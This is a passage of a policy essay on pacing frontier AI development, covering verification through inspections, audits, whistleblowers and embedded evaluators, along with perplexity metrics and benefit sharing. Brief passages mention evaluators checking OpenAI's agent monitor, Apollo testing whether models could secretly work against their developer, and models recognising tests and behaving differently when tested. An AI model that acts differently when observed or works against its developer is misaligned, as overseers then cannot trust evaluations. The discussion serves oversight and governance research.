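This reply is partly convincing, because a follower that learns partly by copying will slow down when the leader does. But the same policies make a shared limit harder to negotiate. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter article on the September essay, Alberto quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to "curb China's AI development" and preserve American dominance. Amodei does say that the United States should slow down while keeping its lead, so this reading is not simply propaganda, although he can answer that his limits would bind American companies first. Beijing would have more reason to take part if a limit applied equally to both countries and brought some relief from the controls, which Amodei does not offer.

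### Regulatory capture

Amodei's plan exempts smaller companies until they approach the frontier, which partly answers David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. However, a start-up could then face a heavy burden just as it became a serious competitor. Amodei's refusal to weaken liability also counts against the charge, since a company trying to write rules for its own benefit would normally want protection from lawsuits.

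Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, likes the essay but thinks Anthropic's lobbying shows that it wants weak rules. According to Common Dreams, the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted was an October draft that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophe was imminent. Amodei writes that passing his principles will be one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests that others write the strong bill the essay describes, to test whether Anthropic supports it.

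The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam worries more about the regulator. He objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Amodei would require a clear procedure before an agency could block a model. Courts and independent evaluators could also check the agency, but an administration could still use the power to block models to favour one developer.

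### Too little, or too much delay

Supporters of a ban think Amodei's plan leaves the main danger in place. Andrew Yoon of the safety organisation CivAI said that nothing in it "would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating from where it is today". The illustrative figures support this claim for the waiting period, but not necessarily for the thresholds, whose effect depends on where an agency sets them.

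Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project raise the more basic objection that scientists do not know how to reliably predict a model's dangers, so a regulator that judges models one at a time may approve dangerous ones. This is a serious problem for OpenAI's thresholds too. A regulator could refuse permission whenever the evidence was unclear, but the result might be close to the pause that Amodei rejects.

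Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. The first reason applies only to a pause that excludes those states. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone, and complains that he never explains why he is confident that developers can build AI safely. Without that explanation, it is hard to tell whether Amodei and the supporters of a ban disagree mainly about China or about the technology.

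Delay also postpones any benefits of AI. Amodei feels this personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He replies that progress "will still seem fast" and that society would gain time to decide how to use the technology. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the danger. Suppose, again only for illustration, that advanced AI would bring equal benefits every year for a century and that a catastrophe would destroy them all. A one-year delay would lose about 1% of the benefits, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about one percentage point. People who are already ill might reasonably want a much larger reduction in risk for the same delay, since they may not live to see the benefits it protects.

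## How rivals could check that an agreement is kept

The public could not confirm that Anthropic had delayed its next pretraining run. Tech Trenches points out that the company's own documents are the only source for both the original and new dates. A rival deciding whether to slow down in return would want better evidence. In July 2026, the employee letter "Pacing the Frontier" asked for tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time, Fortune reported.

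### Why inspection is hard to accept

The openness needed to detect cheating can also expose secrets. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states keep paying for arms races when an agreement would leave both sides better off. They argue that fear of secret cheating does not fully explain this, because a state could let in enough inspectors to prove that it was complying. But inspectors who search a military base for banned weapons may also find out how to attack it.

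An agreement can therefore hold only if monitoring is likely enough to catch cheating but does not reveal so much that the monitoring side would rather exploit its advantage than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

A simplified example shows the problem from the inspected side. Suppose that keeping an agreement is worth 8 to a developer and that cheating undetected is worth 13. If the others detect the cheating, the race resumes, which is worth 3. With a chance q of detection, keeping the agreement pays when

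8 ≥ 13(1 − q) + 3q

or when q is at least 0.5. If rivals could detect 20% of breaches without inspections, inspections would have to add another 30 percentage points. Suppose that each 10 points cost the developer 1 in leaked secrets. The agreement is then still worth 5, and the developer should sign. If each 10 points cost 2, the agreement is worth only 2, which is less than the race. The developer would refuse inspection even if it had no intention of cheating.

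Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in three historical cases. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use the results to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Other countries could not be sure of this, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspections would reveal its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker. The most successful agreement of that period limited only the largest warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

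AI developers have more to lose from an inspection than a navy did when inspectors counted its warships, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. Training methods are also hard to protect, because an engineer can remember a useful one and take it to another company.

Some facts are much safer to reveal than others. An inspector could check that a developer kept to an agreed waiting period before using a new model by learning when the model finished training and which models the research staff used afterwards. Neither fact would help a rival build the model, though the dates might reveal something about the developer's plans.

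Limits on AI are harder to verify than limits on warships. A large data centre is visible by satellite, but the same building can be used to train a frontier model or answer customers' questions. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma that states want to limit military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology. To tell permitted from forbidden work in a data centre, an inspector has to look at what the chips are doing, which could expose the operator's secrets.

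### Reports, audits and whistleblowers

Published risk reports expose few secrets because each company decides what to put in them, but that also makes them weak evidence, since a rival cannot tell what a company left out. Amodei conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). The reports are still useful, and thezvi finds that those from Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google often contain embarrassing or alarming facts.

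An independent audit can test whether a company's statements are true. To check that a company observed an agreed waiting period, the auditor could compare training records with the logs of the company's research tools, then publish only whether the company had complied. Audits can miss anything that happens between visits, and a company can leave a secret project out of the records it hands over. AI auditors also lack the common methods that financial auditors have developed over generations.

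Employees may know about a project that auditors never see. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use. They are less sure how well these would work, because that depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal those people are.

The number of people matters a great deal. If 50 employees know about a forbidden training run and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is

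1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%

If each employee who knows of a violation has a 2% chance of reporting it, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 64% with 50 employees and 18% with 10. A large training run needs many people, so it is harder to hide than a small change to a test. But if fear of dismissal reduces each person's chance of reporting to 0.5%, the chance that at least one of the 50 reports the run falls to 22%. The real figure could be lower still, because colleagues often share the same loyalties and fears.

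OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified but thinks they could discourage others from speaking to evaluators. A law could reduce this effect by protecting employees who report breaches confidentially to a named public body. Such reports would not have to make trade secrets public.

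### Embedded evaluators

Evaluators who work inside a company can look for things that its reports leave out. On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to give such evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and Sam Altman matched the promise the same day. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished products and how it trained its models. Amodei called this the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

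The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on terms. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets (CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). The table shows the main arrangements since July.

| Evaluator | Company and period | What it examines | Main limits |
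|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August | The system that monitors OpenAI's agents | One researcher from each, with an escort |
| METR | Anthropic, announced 15 October | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged files or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic, announced 15 October | The risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
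| Apollo Research | OpenAI, four months, agreed in November | Whether models could secretly work against their developer | Restrictions on publishing what employees say |
| METR | OpenAI, agreed in November | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run only in the first phase |
| Transluce | OpenAI, six weeks, agreed in November | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results about internal models |
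| Goodfire | OpenAI, agreed in November | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to what Amodei promised. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, six METR employees have roughly the office space, computers and internal access he described, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow deletions. METR can publicly dispute those deletions without revealing the deleted material.

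The ban on seeing model architecture could still be a serious gap, because some designs make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, and an evaluator would want to know if a company had adopted one. The team is also small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He said they would struggle just to keep up with the documents.

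Anthropic's choice of the consulting company Accenture as its first named evaluator raised a question about independence. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the evaluation and already had a business partnership with Accenture. An evaluator that hopes for other contracts with a developer has a reason to be lenient. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties.

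OpenAI's arrangements fall further short of the access an employee has. After the summer pilot, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could delete sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The November terms improve on this, at least for Apollo, which can explain how deletions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

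thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but objects that the projects are short, that the evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four November projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job. The three dismissed researchers also see the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI says the projects fulfil its commitments under the White House accord. thezvi finds that plausible, but the accord asked for less than Altman had promised.

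Evaluators' level of access affects whether they can check an agreement on how fast to develop AI. METR's staff at Anthropic could probably confirm whether the company had delayed its training run, even if the public could not. But an evaluator who may examine only one of OpenAI's training runs cannot rule out that the company is conducting another.

A pacing agreement could require the evaluators to issue a short weekly statement on whether each company had kept to the limit. The statement would reveal very little about a company's methods, and rivals would learn of a breach sooner, which is important in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Only the evaluators, not the rivals, would need enough access to justify the statement.

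### Methods between states

The United States and China are unlikely to let each other's evaluators work inside their leading AI companies. Baker and colleagues therefore look for ways to check large-scale computing, which they define as the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, while keeping models, data and code confidential. Each state would declare what its large data centres had run, and inspectors would check that the declarations were true and omitted no large data centres or collections of chips.

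| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and locating chips | Missing chips and undeclared sites | What the chips are doing | Partial sales records, but no international register |
| Satellites and other intelligence | Large data centres | Small sites and the type of work | States already use it |
| Power meters and other sensors | More computing than a state declared | Small projects within the margin of error | Needs more research and trusted sensors |
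| Declarations with partial re-runs | False descriptions of a training run | Code or data designed to fool the check | Needs secure computers that both sides trust |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Work that does not match the declaration | Work disguised as something permitted | Could fit existing chips, but the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Chips that attest to what they ran | Use of an undeclared program or model | Work on older chips or chips with hidden flaws | Basic features exist, but secure versions do not |
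| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any breach that employees know about | Breaches by a small and loyal group | Could start soonest |

A trusted computer can locate a chip by sending it a message and timing the signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The method can expose a chip that has moved to another continent, but it cannot show what the chip is computing. The Chip Security Act, one of three bills that Amodei supports according to thezvi, would require location checks for advanced chips that American companies export.

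Power meters help inspectors estimate how much computing a site has done. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and its power use over 90 days suggests that all of them were busy, for a total of 900,000 chip-days. If the operator has declared only 800,000, inspectors should ask about the other 100,000, which is enough to run about 1,100 chips for the whole period. But if the estimate could be wrong by up to 5%, an operator could hide 45,000 chip-days, the work of 500 chips running continuously. This would not matter much at one site, but a state with a hundred such sites could hide the work of 50,000 chips.

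Inspectors also need to know whether the chips did the work that was declared. A developer could save copies of a model at many points during training. The inspectors would pick some of the intervals between copies at random, repeat the training on a secure computer and compare the results. If the developer had falsified 5% of the intervals, checking 50 at random would have a more than 90% chance of finding at least one. The secure computer would let the inspectors check the work without taking the model away. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different runs, so inspectors would have to allow for small differences, and a cheat might exploit that allowance.

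Attestation would build part of the inspection into the chip. When the chip starts a program, it computes a digital fingerprint of the code and signs it with a secret key. An inspector can then check whether the fingerprint matches that of the declared program without seeing the data. This could have a smaller margin of error than any of the other methods, but whoever designed or made the chip might have built in a way to forge the signature. China therefore has reason to distrust an American chip that reports on its owner, and the United States would likewise distrust a Chinese one.

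Because every method has gaps, Baker and colleagues recommend using several independent ones. If three such methods each had a 40% chance of detecting a breach, there would be a 78% chance that at least one detected it. They found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but say the hardware methods will probably remain easy to evade until there is much more research and testing. Their study is also a working paper without formal peer review.

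Baker and colleagues warn that verification could also expose sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power. A device that can report a forbidden training run might also be able to stop a permitted one, so they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

Governments could begin research on verification before they agree on any limit. IFP, an American policy institute, recommended in 2026 that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes develop the technical capacity together. This would be useful even if the talks moved slowly, because a government can hardly promise to accept inspections that nobody knows how to carry out.

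### What to measure

Even a perfect inspection shows only whether a developer has obeyed the rule as written. Baker and colleagues note that someone must separately work out whether a rule, such as a limit on training operations, reduces the danger.

Computing power is the easiest quantity to check from outside, but developers keep learning to do more with it. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) thinks such gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If a dangerous model needs 8,000 chips today and better training methods halve this number three times, a developer could then train it on 1,000 chips. That would probably be below the limit, and perhaps below the scale at which the verification methods in the table work well.

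Perplexity would reflect many of these gains because it does not depend on how much computing a model needed. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's results as the logarithm of perplexity, where lower is still better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model that scored about 0.76 produced important new results in mathematics. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

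OpenAI's results show how much a limit based only on perplexity could miss. GPT-5.2 scored close to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released almost three years earlier. thezvi concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. OpenAI says such reasoning does not lower perplexity, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

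Comparing different companies is even harder. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measured its models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training, and no other company has published comparable figures. Companies also use different tokenisers, the programs that divide text into the small pieces (tokens) that a model predicts.

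The tokeniser alone can make two equally good models look different. Suppose that two developers test their models on the same 1,000 characters of text and that both models give the whole text exactly the same probability. The negative logarithm of that probability is 200. Log-perplexity is this total divided by the number of tokens:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250 | 200 |
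| Reported log-perplexity | 200 / 250 = 0.80 | 200 / 200 = 1.00 |
| Result per character | 200 / 1,000 = 0.20 | 200 / 1,000 = 0.20 |

If an agreement required extra safeguards for models that score below 0.85, Developer A would have to stop and add them while Developer B carried on. B could gain an advantage by choosing a tokeniser that uses fewer tokens. Dividing by characters instead of tokens solves this problem, but only if both developers test on the same text. If A tested its model on repetitive computer code and B used legal documents, A's model would probably get a better score without being more capable.

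A neutral body could keep a secret text and run every developer's model on it. The body would have to replace the text from time to time in case it leaked into training data. It could tell the other parties only whether a model had passed the limit, which would protect the commercial information that Pachocki revealed. thezvi suggests tracking how perplexity changes within each company's family of models until such a body exists.

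Tests of what a model can do are closer to the danger an agreement is meant to prevent, but their results depend on how someone runs the model, as Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. A developer that wanted to stay below a limit would prefer to report the lower score, so the agreement would have to let evaluators use the best available software and ample computing power. Pachocki also expects models to get better at recognising tests, so a model might behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

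The measures that best indicate danger also require the most access. Inspectors can estimate computing power from outside a company, but measuring perplexity requires running the unfinished model. A good test of the model's ability to attack software may take weeks with its safeguards switched off. Two governments that distrust each other might therefore have to start with a limit on computing power and lower it as training methods improve. Companies under the same national law could use capability tests much sooner.

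## Sharing the benefits and building jointly

A developer that would lose everything by coming second has a strong reason to cheat, even under close inspection. Sharing the gains would weaken that reason, because a developer that came second would still receive some of them.

### How sharing changes the choice

Suppose two equally matched developers compete for a prize of 100, and the loser gets nothing. If they agree beforehand that the winner will keep 70 and pay the loser 30, each still expects 50 on average, but the difference between winning and losing falls from 100 to 40.

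Now suppose that one of them could skip a safety test. This would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 60%, but add a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Without sharing, skipping the test is worth

0.9 × (0.6 × 100) = 54

which is more than 50, so the developer skips it. With sharing, skipping the test is worth

0.9 × (0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30) = 48.6

so the developer runs the test. Skipping now pays only if it adds less than about 7% to the risk of disaster, compared with about 17% before. Sharing makes the developer more careful, but it would still accept a 5% chance of disaster to get ahead.

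In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the same split lowers enmity (how much a team minds losing) from 1 to about 0.57. A team leading by 0.2 can then choose a safety level of 0.35 instead of 0.2.

The effect depends on whether developers trust each other to pay. If a developer intends to keep its own promise but thinks its rival is only 50% likely to pay, losing is worth 15 to it, and the gain from coming first is 55 instead of 40. The money must also go to those who might otherwise race, which many proposals for sharing AI's benefits do not require.

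### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise to give away part of any extreme profits before any of them has a serious prospect of earning them. The amount depends on a company's profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The rates work like income tax bands, so a company always keeps some of each extra dollar.

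In the paper's example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It would owe:

| Band, as a share of gross world product | Profit in the band | Rate | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $2,412 billion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | $0 | 50% | $0 |
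| Total | $5,000 billion | | $488.12 billion |

The promise costs little when a company makes it. O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million, assuming the company has a 1% chance of ever earning such profits and discounts future payments at 10% a year, though the same assumptions seem to give about $1 billion. They think American law would allow the promise, because courts judge such decisions by their expected cost at the time. They compare it to the share options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was small. Those options later brought him more than $5.3 billion.

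But the clause would do little to slow a race. The company in the example gives away just under 10% of its profit, so the gain from coming first would fall only from 100 to about 90. The money also goes to humanity in general, not to the company's rivals. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause mainly to deal with unemployment, inequality and instability, though they suggest that spreading the money across borders could also reduce competition between countries.

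They concede that taxing these profits might be better overall. But a company can sign the clause without waiting for a political majority, and most taxes are spent in the country that collects them.

### Access, computing power and money

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, compare three things that leading countries and companies could share.

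| What they share | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, data and expertise | Recipients can build their own systems | It may create more competitors at the frontier |
| Access to finished models | The provider can monitor use | Recipients depend on the provider |
| Money | Recipients can spend it on what they need most | Donors have little reason to give large sums |

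Access alone may not help the poorest countries much. In early 2025, a year's subscription to ChatGPT at $20 a month cost at least a fifth of the average yearly income in those countries, and about a third of the world's people had no reliable internet connection.

Leading states could offer these benefits only to countries that accept safety rules. Without such an offer, a country with no frontier developer has little reason to join an agreement that might hold back its industry. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also describes a penalty for staying out, where states that met the standards would restrict trade in AI products with those that did not.

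The form of sharing also affects the race. Dennis and colleagues cite a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which sharing technology can bring a lagging state close enough to the leader that it joins a race it would otherwise avoid. Sharing money is safer in this respect because it makes losing less painful without directly improving the recipient's chances of winning, although the recipient could spend the money on chips.

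### A joint laboratory

Rivals could also build the technology together. People often compare this idea to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes three versions of a "CERN for AI". One would provide computing power for any large AI project, another would train frontier models, and a third would study only how to understand and control AI.

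A joint laboratory that trained frontier models could end the race among its members and pay the high fixed costs of safety and security once, but only if the members closed their own projects. Otherwise, the laboratory would be one more competitor. The proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would avoid this problem by banning advanced development everywhere else, but that ban would need the same kind of inspection and enforcement as any other.

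A laboratory limited to allies would be easier to set up. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes one led by the United States, in which governments and companies would jointly buy a computing cluster and train a model on it. People in member countries could use the model directly or through licensed local companies. But China would probably see the laboratory as a stronger American competitor, so it might speed up its own AI development.

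A monopoly would bring its own danger, because whoever controlled the laboratory would control the most powerful AI in the world. Giving each member a vote and using outside inspectors could limit this power, but would also slow decisions in an emergency.

A laboratory that did only safety research would avoid most of these problems. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes one that would have a great deal of computing power and would study leading models by agreement with their developers. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that such a project could still spread dangerous knowledge and give companies an excuse to do less safety research themselves. It recommends strictly limiting membership and giving the companies' own safety researchers joint appointments.

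CERN is an encouraging example of countries sharing an expensive machine, but it publishes its results and does no military work. Its members gave up no strategic advantage by joining.

### What existed by late 2026

Current programmes mostly spread AI to more people and countries. They do little to reduce the reward for coming first.

| Project | What it offers | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Global fund for AI, proposed by the UN secretary-general | Basic AI capacity in developing countries | Target of $3 billion |
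| Current AI, launched in Paris in February 2025 | Open data and tools for public purposes | $400 million at launch |
| European Union "gigafactories", announced in February 2025 | Computing power for European companies and researchers | €20 billion |
| Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, New Delhi, February 2026 | Wider access to basic AI resources | No sum attached |

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) describes the UN fund as one of several recent proposals for sharing computing power and expertise. The European Commission has compared the gigafactories to a CERN for AI, but they serve Europe's own industry. Economic Security Project's *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025) finds that this domestic focus is common, with governments building computing centres, datasets and models to suit their national goals.

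The charter is part of the New Delhi Declaration, which was supported by 89 countries and international organisations, including the United States, China and the European Union, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*. The declaration, reproduced in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, calls the charter "voluntary and non-binding". Frontier developers also made voluntary pledges at the summit to broaden access to their models, as Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* reports.

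The largest sums at New Delhi were investments. EnterpriseAM reports pledges of $250 billion for AI infrastructure in India and another $20 billion for advanced technology companies, while Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives a figure of $200 billion. The investors expect a return, so these pledges are closer to ordinary business than to benefit sharing.

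None of these projects appears to offer benefits in return for accepting limits on dangerous AI. Amodei's coalition of democracies would, but it is still only a proposal.

### Whether the winner would pay

A company that promises to share enormous profits may regret the promise once it has made them. OpenAI at first capped its investors' returns, with any profit above the cap going to its non-profit parent. Dennis and colleagues noted in early 2025 that it was planning to drop this structure to attract investment. That October it switched to ordinary shares, of which the non-profit received about 26%. The non-profit may still become very rich, but it will no longer get all the profit above the cap, which would have mattered most if OpenAI had been extremely successful.

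Governments have a poor record of sharing wealth too. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy donor countries met the UN target of spending 0.7% of national income on foreign aid.

Developers could make the promise more reliable by transferring something before they know who will win. If two companies each gave the other a right to 30% of their future profits, they would get the 70–30 split from the example whoever won, and a court could enforce it. But competition authorities would probably object, because companies that share profits have less reason to compete on price. Dennis and colleagues describe another option, in which a public body could instead buy shares in AI companies now and distribute the dividends internationally.

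Neither arrangement would work as well between rival states. No court could force a dominant power to pay, and a military advantage is valuable only while the other side lacks it. Sharing the profits of AI would not reassure a government that mainly feared defeat.

### Dangerous access and dependence

Sharing powerful models could also help criminals and hostile states. Dennis and colleagues warn that the harm from misuse or a more intense race could outweigh all the benefits. To limit these risks, a developer could keep a model on its own computers and let others use it under supervision. Governments could also share narrower systems, such as tools for farming or health care, which are harder to turn into weapons.

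The safest kind of access is also the easiest to withdraw. A country that remembers the American ban in June 2026 on foreign use of Anthropic's newest models may not accept lasting limits on its own AI industry in return for access to another country's AI. It could ask for its own computing centre instead, but that would be harder to supervise and could help it join the race to build artificial general intelligence.

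### The Baruch Plan

The United States offered to pool its atomic technology in 1946, when no other country had the bomb. That March, a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed a UN Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and dangerous nuclear plants and do its own research, even on weapons. It would spread its facilities among several countries so that none would gain a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed. A joint AI laboratory could spread its facilities in the same way, though a stolen model would be much easier to move than a reactor.

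Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the UN in June, made it harsher. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), he wanted to remove the Security Council veto on atomic matters and begin with a survey of Soviet resources. The United States would have given up little at that stage. The Soviet Union instead proposed destroying all atomic weapons within three months and keeping the veto. In December, ten countries voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

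Each government wanted the other to give up its advantage first. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors, while many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. The original proposal also relied on treating nuclear fuel to make it useless for bombs, which turned out not to work. Safeguards on a shared AI model could fail in a similar way, because people who have downloaded a model can often remove them.

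This is a single case, and AI differs from the atomic bomb in several ways:

- Governments controlled nuclear technology in 1946, whereas private companies lead AI development and would have to give up valuable products.
- A country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably retaliate, but there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful.
- Nuclear tests and materials are easier to monitor than software.
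- The United States and China both have advanced AI, so they might find it easier to make equal concessions than two countries of which only one had the bomb.

The first three differences make AI harder to pool than nuclear technology was. The last is more hopeful, and Zaidi and Dafoe agree that a more equal balance of power might have made a bargain easier to reach in 1946.

### Atoms for Peace

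In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a more modest exchange, Atoms for Peace. Countries would get help with peaceful nuclear technology if they accepted oversight and limits on weapons. The United States did not have to give up its own bombs, which made the offer much easier to carry out than the Baruch Plan. The proposal helped create the International Atomic Energy Agency, and far fewer countries have built nuclear weapons than many experts feared.

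Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* explains that the trade in civilian nuclear technology also made it easier for countries to produce fuel for bombs. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

In *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, Hatz gives several reasons why the bargain would be hard to repeat. AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade uranium, and nobody can yet reliably verify that an advanced model is safe. Strong competition makes it harder for a leading country to promise convincingly that it will put safety first. Limiting access to chips could deepen the division between rival blocs.

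The first difference may be smaller than it looks. Käte Hamburger Kolleg's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out that countries also had to negotiate the line between peaceful and dangerous nuclear uses, and that most proliferation crises were disputes about where that line was. Hatz suggests drawing the line for AI by capability, with thresholds much like those Amodei and OpenAI propose. A country could receive shared computing power on condition that it respected such thresholds, but only if the capability tests were good enough for both the provider and the recipient to trust the results.
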